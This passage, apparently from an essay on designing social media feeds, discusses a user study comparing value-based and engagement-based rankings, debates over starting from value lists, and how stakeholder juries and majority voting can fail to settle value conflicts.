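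Each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They described the values that should guide that person's feed, then selected from 15 real Facebook posts and put their selection in order. Finally, they compared the result with a ranking of the same posts by engagement.

Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, nine mentioned informative content and only five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds had more credible sources at the top than the engagement ranking did, and were less similar to that ranking than random orderings of the posts were.

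Participants handled conflicts between values in different ways. One put facts first and entertainment second. Another welcomed some entertainment but not "throwing insults back and forth", a rule that works like a minimum threshold. A third had clear values but hesitated over a post because it seemed accurate and also likely to increase hostility between the parties.

Four of the 20 people produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately because they imagined themselves as the company, and one reasoned that a company wants people to stay on the site as long as possible. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know the American news sources well enough to recognize reliable ones. Two people with the same priorities can therefore produce very different feeds if one knows more about the content.

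The results might be less favourable to stated values with other participants or a different task. Kim and colleagues excluded people who showed no gap between what they said they wanted and what they reacted to, so the remaining participants were already likely to reject a ranking by engagement. Participants also curated the feed for someone else and never had to use it themselves. A person who chooses serious news for a fictional activist might find the same selection dull after a day at work.

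### Whether to start from a list

The participants in that study got no list of values to choose from. Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued in 2009 for finding values this way, starting with the people and the setting. They warned that designers who start with a list project its values onto the situation and may miss others that matter there. The focus groups at Israeli universities, where nobody used the blank cards to add a value, are consistent with this concern.

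*Values as hypotheses* (JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, 2015) questions whether designers can identify values first and apply them afterwards. Following the philosopher John Dewey, it argues that a value is only a hypothesis until designers confirm it through what they make. For example, a team might promote "community" by recommending neighbourhood groups, then find that residents mostly use the groups to complain about newcomers. The team would have learned something about what it meant by community that no definition written beforehand would have taught it.

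However, starting without a list can leave values out, as Kim and colleagues' study also shows. Their participants' values fell into six groups: balance and diversity, accuracy, sensitivity, informativeness, relevance and entertainment. Privacy, fairness to creators, labor and environmental sustainability are missing. These omissions are unsurprising in an exercise about ordering 15 news posts, but much of a product team's work is just as narrow. A checklist can help the team consider values that the task itself would never suggest.

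A team could get much of both benefits by holding an open discussion before consulting the list. People would describe what matters to them in their own words, then check the list for anything they had overlooked, but they would still have to set priorities.

### Letting stakeholders decide

Stray and colleagues mention juries of users and citizens' assemblies as ways to involve more people in such decisions. Both would give a decision more legitimacy than a product team can, and members could discuss a conflict before voting on it.

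Majority voting may not produce a single ranking of values, even when each person has a clear one. Suppose a jury has three groups of equal size. The first prefers safety, then expression, then usefulness. The second prefers expression, then usefulness, then safety, and the third prefers usefulness, then safety, then expression. Two of the three groups prefer safety to expression, two prefer expression to usefulness, and two prefer usefulness to safety. These majority preferences form a cycle, so a vote on each pair produces no overall winner.

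Social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to combine preferences, offers rules for breaking such a circle, but different rules can produce different winners. Stray and colleagues add that people may misrepresent what they want. For instance, a creator has a reason to claim that their videos are relevant to everyone. Preferences may also be uninformed, or shaped by addiction or low expectations.

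Someone also has to decide who votes and on what. A jury of users might vote to demote posts by an unpopular minority. To prevent this, a platform would have to set some rights that the jury could not override. The platform, a regulator or a legislature would have to choose those rights before the jury met.
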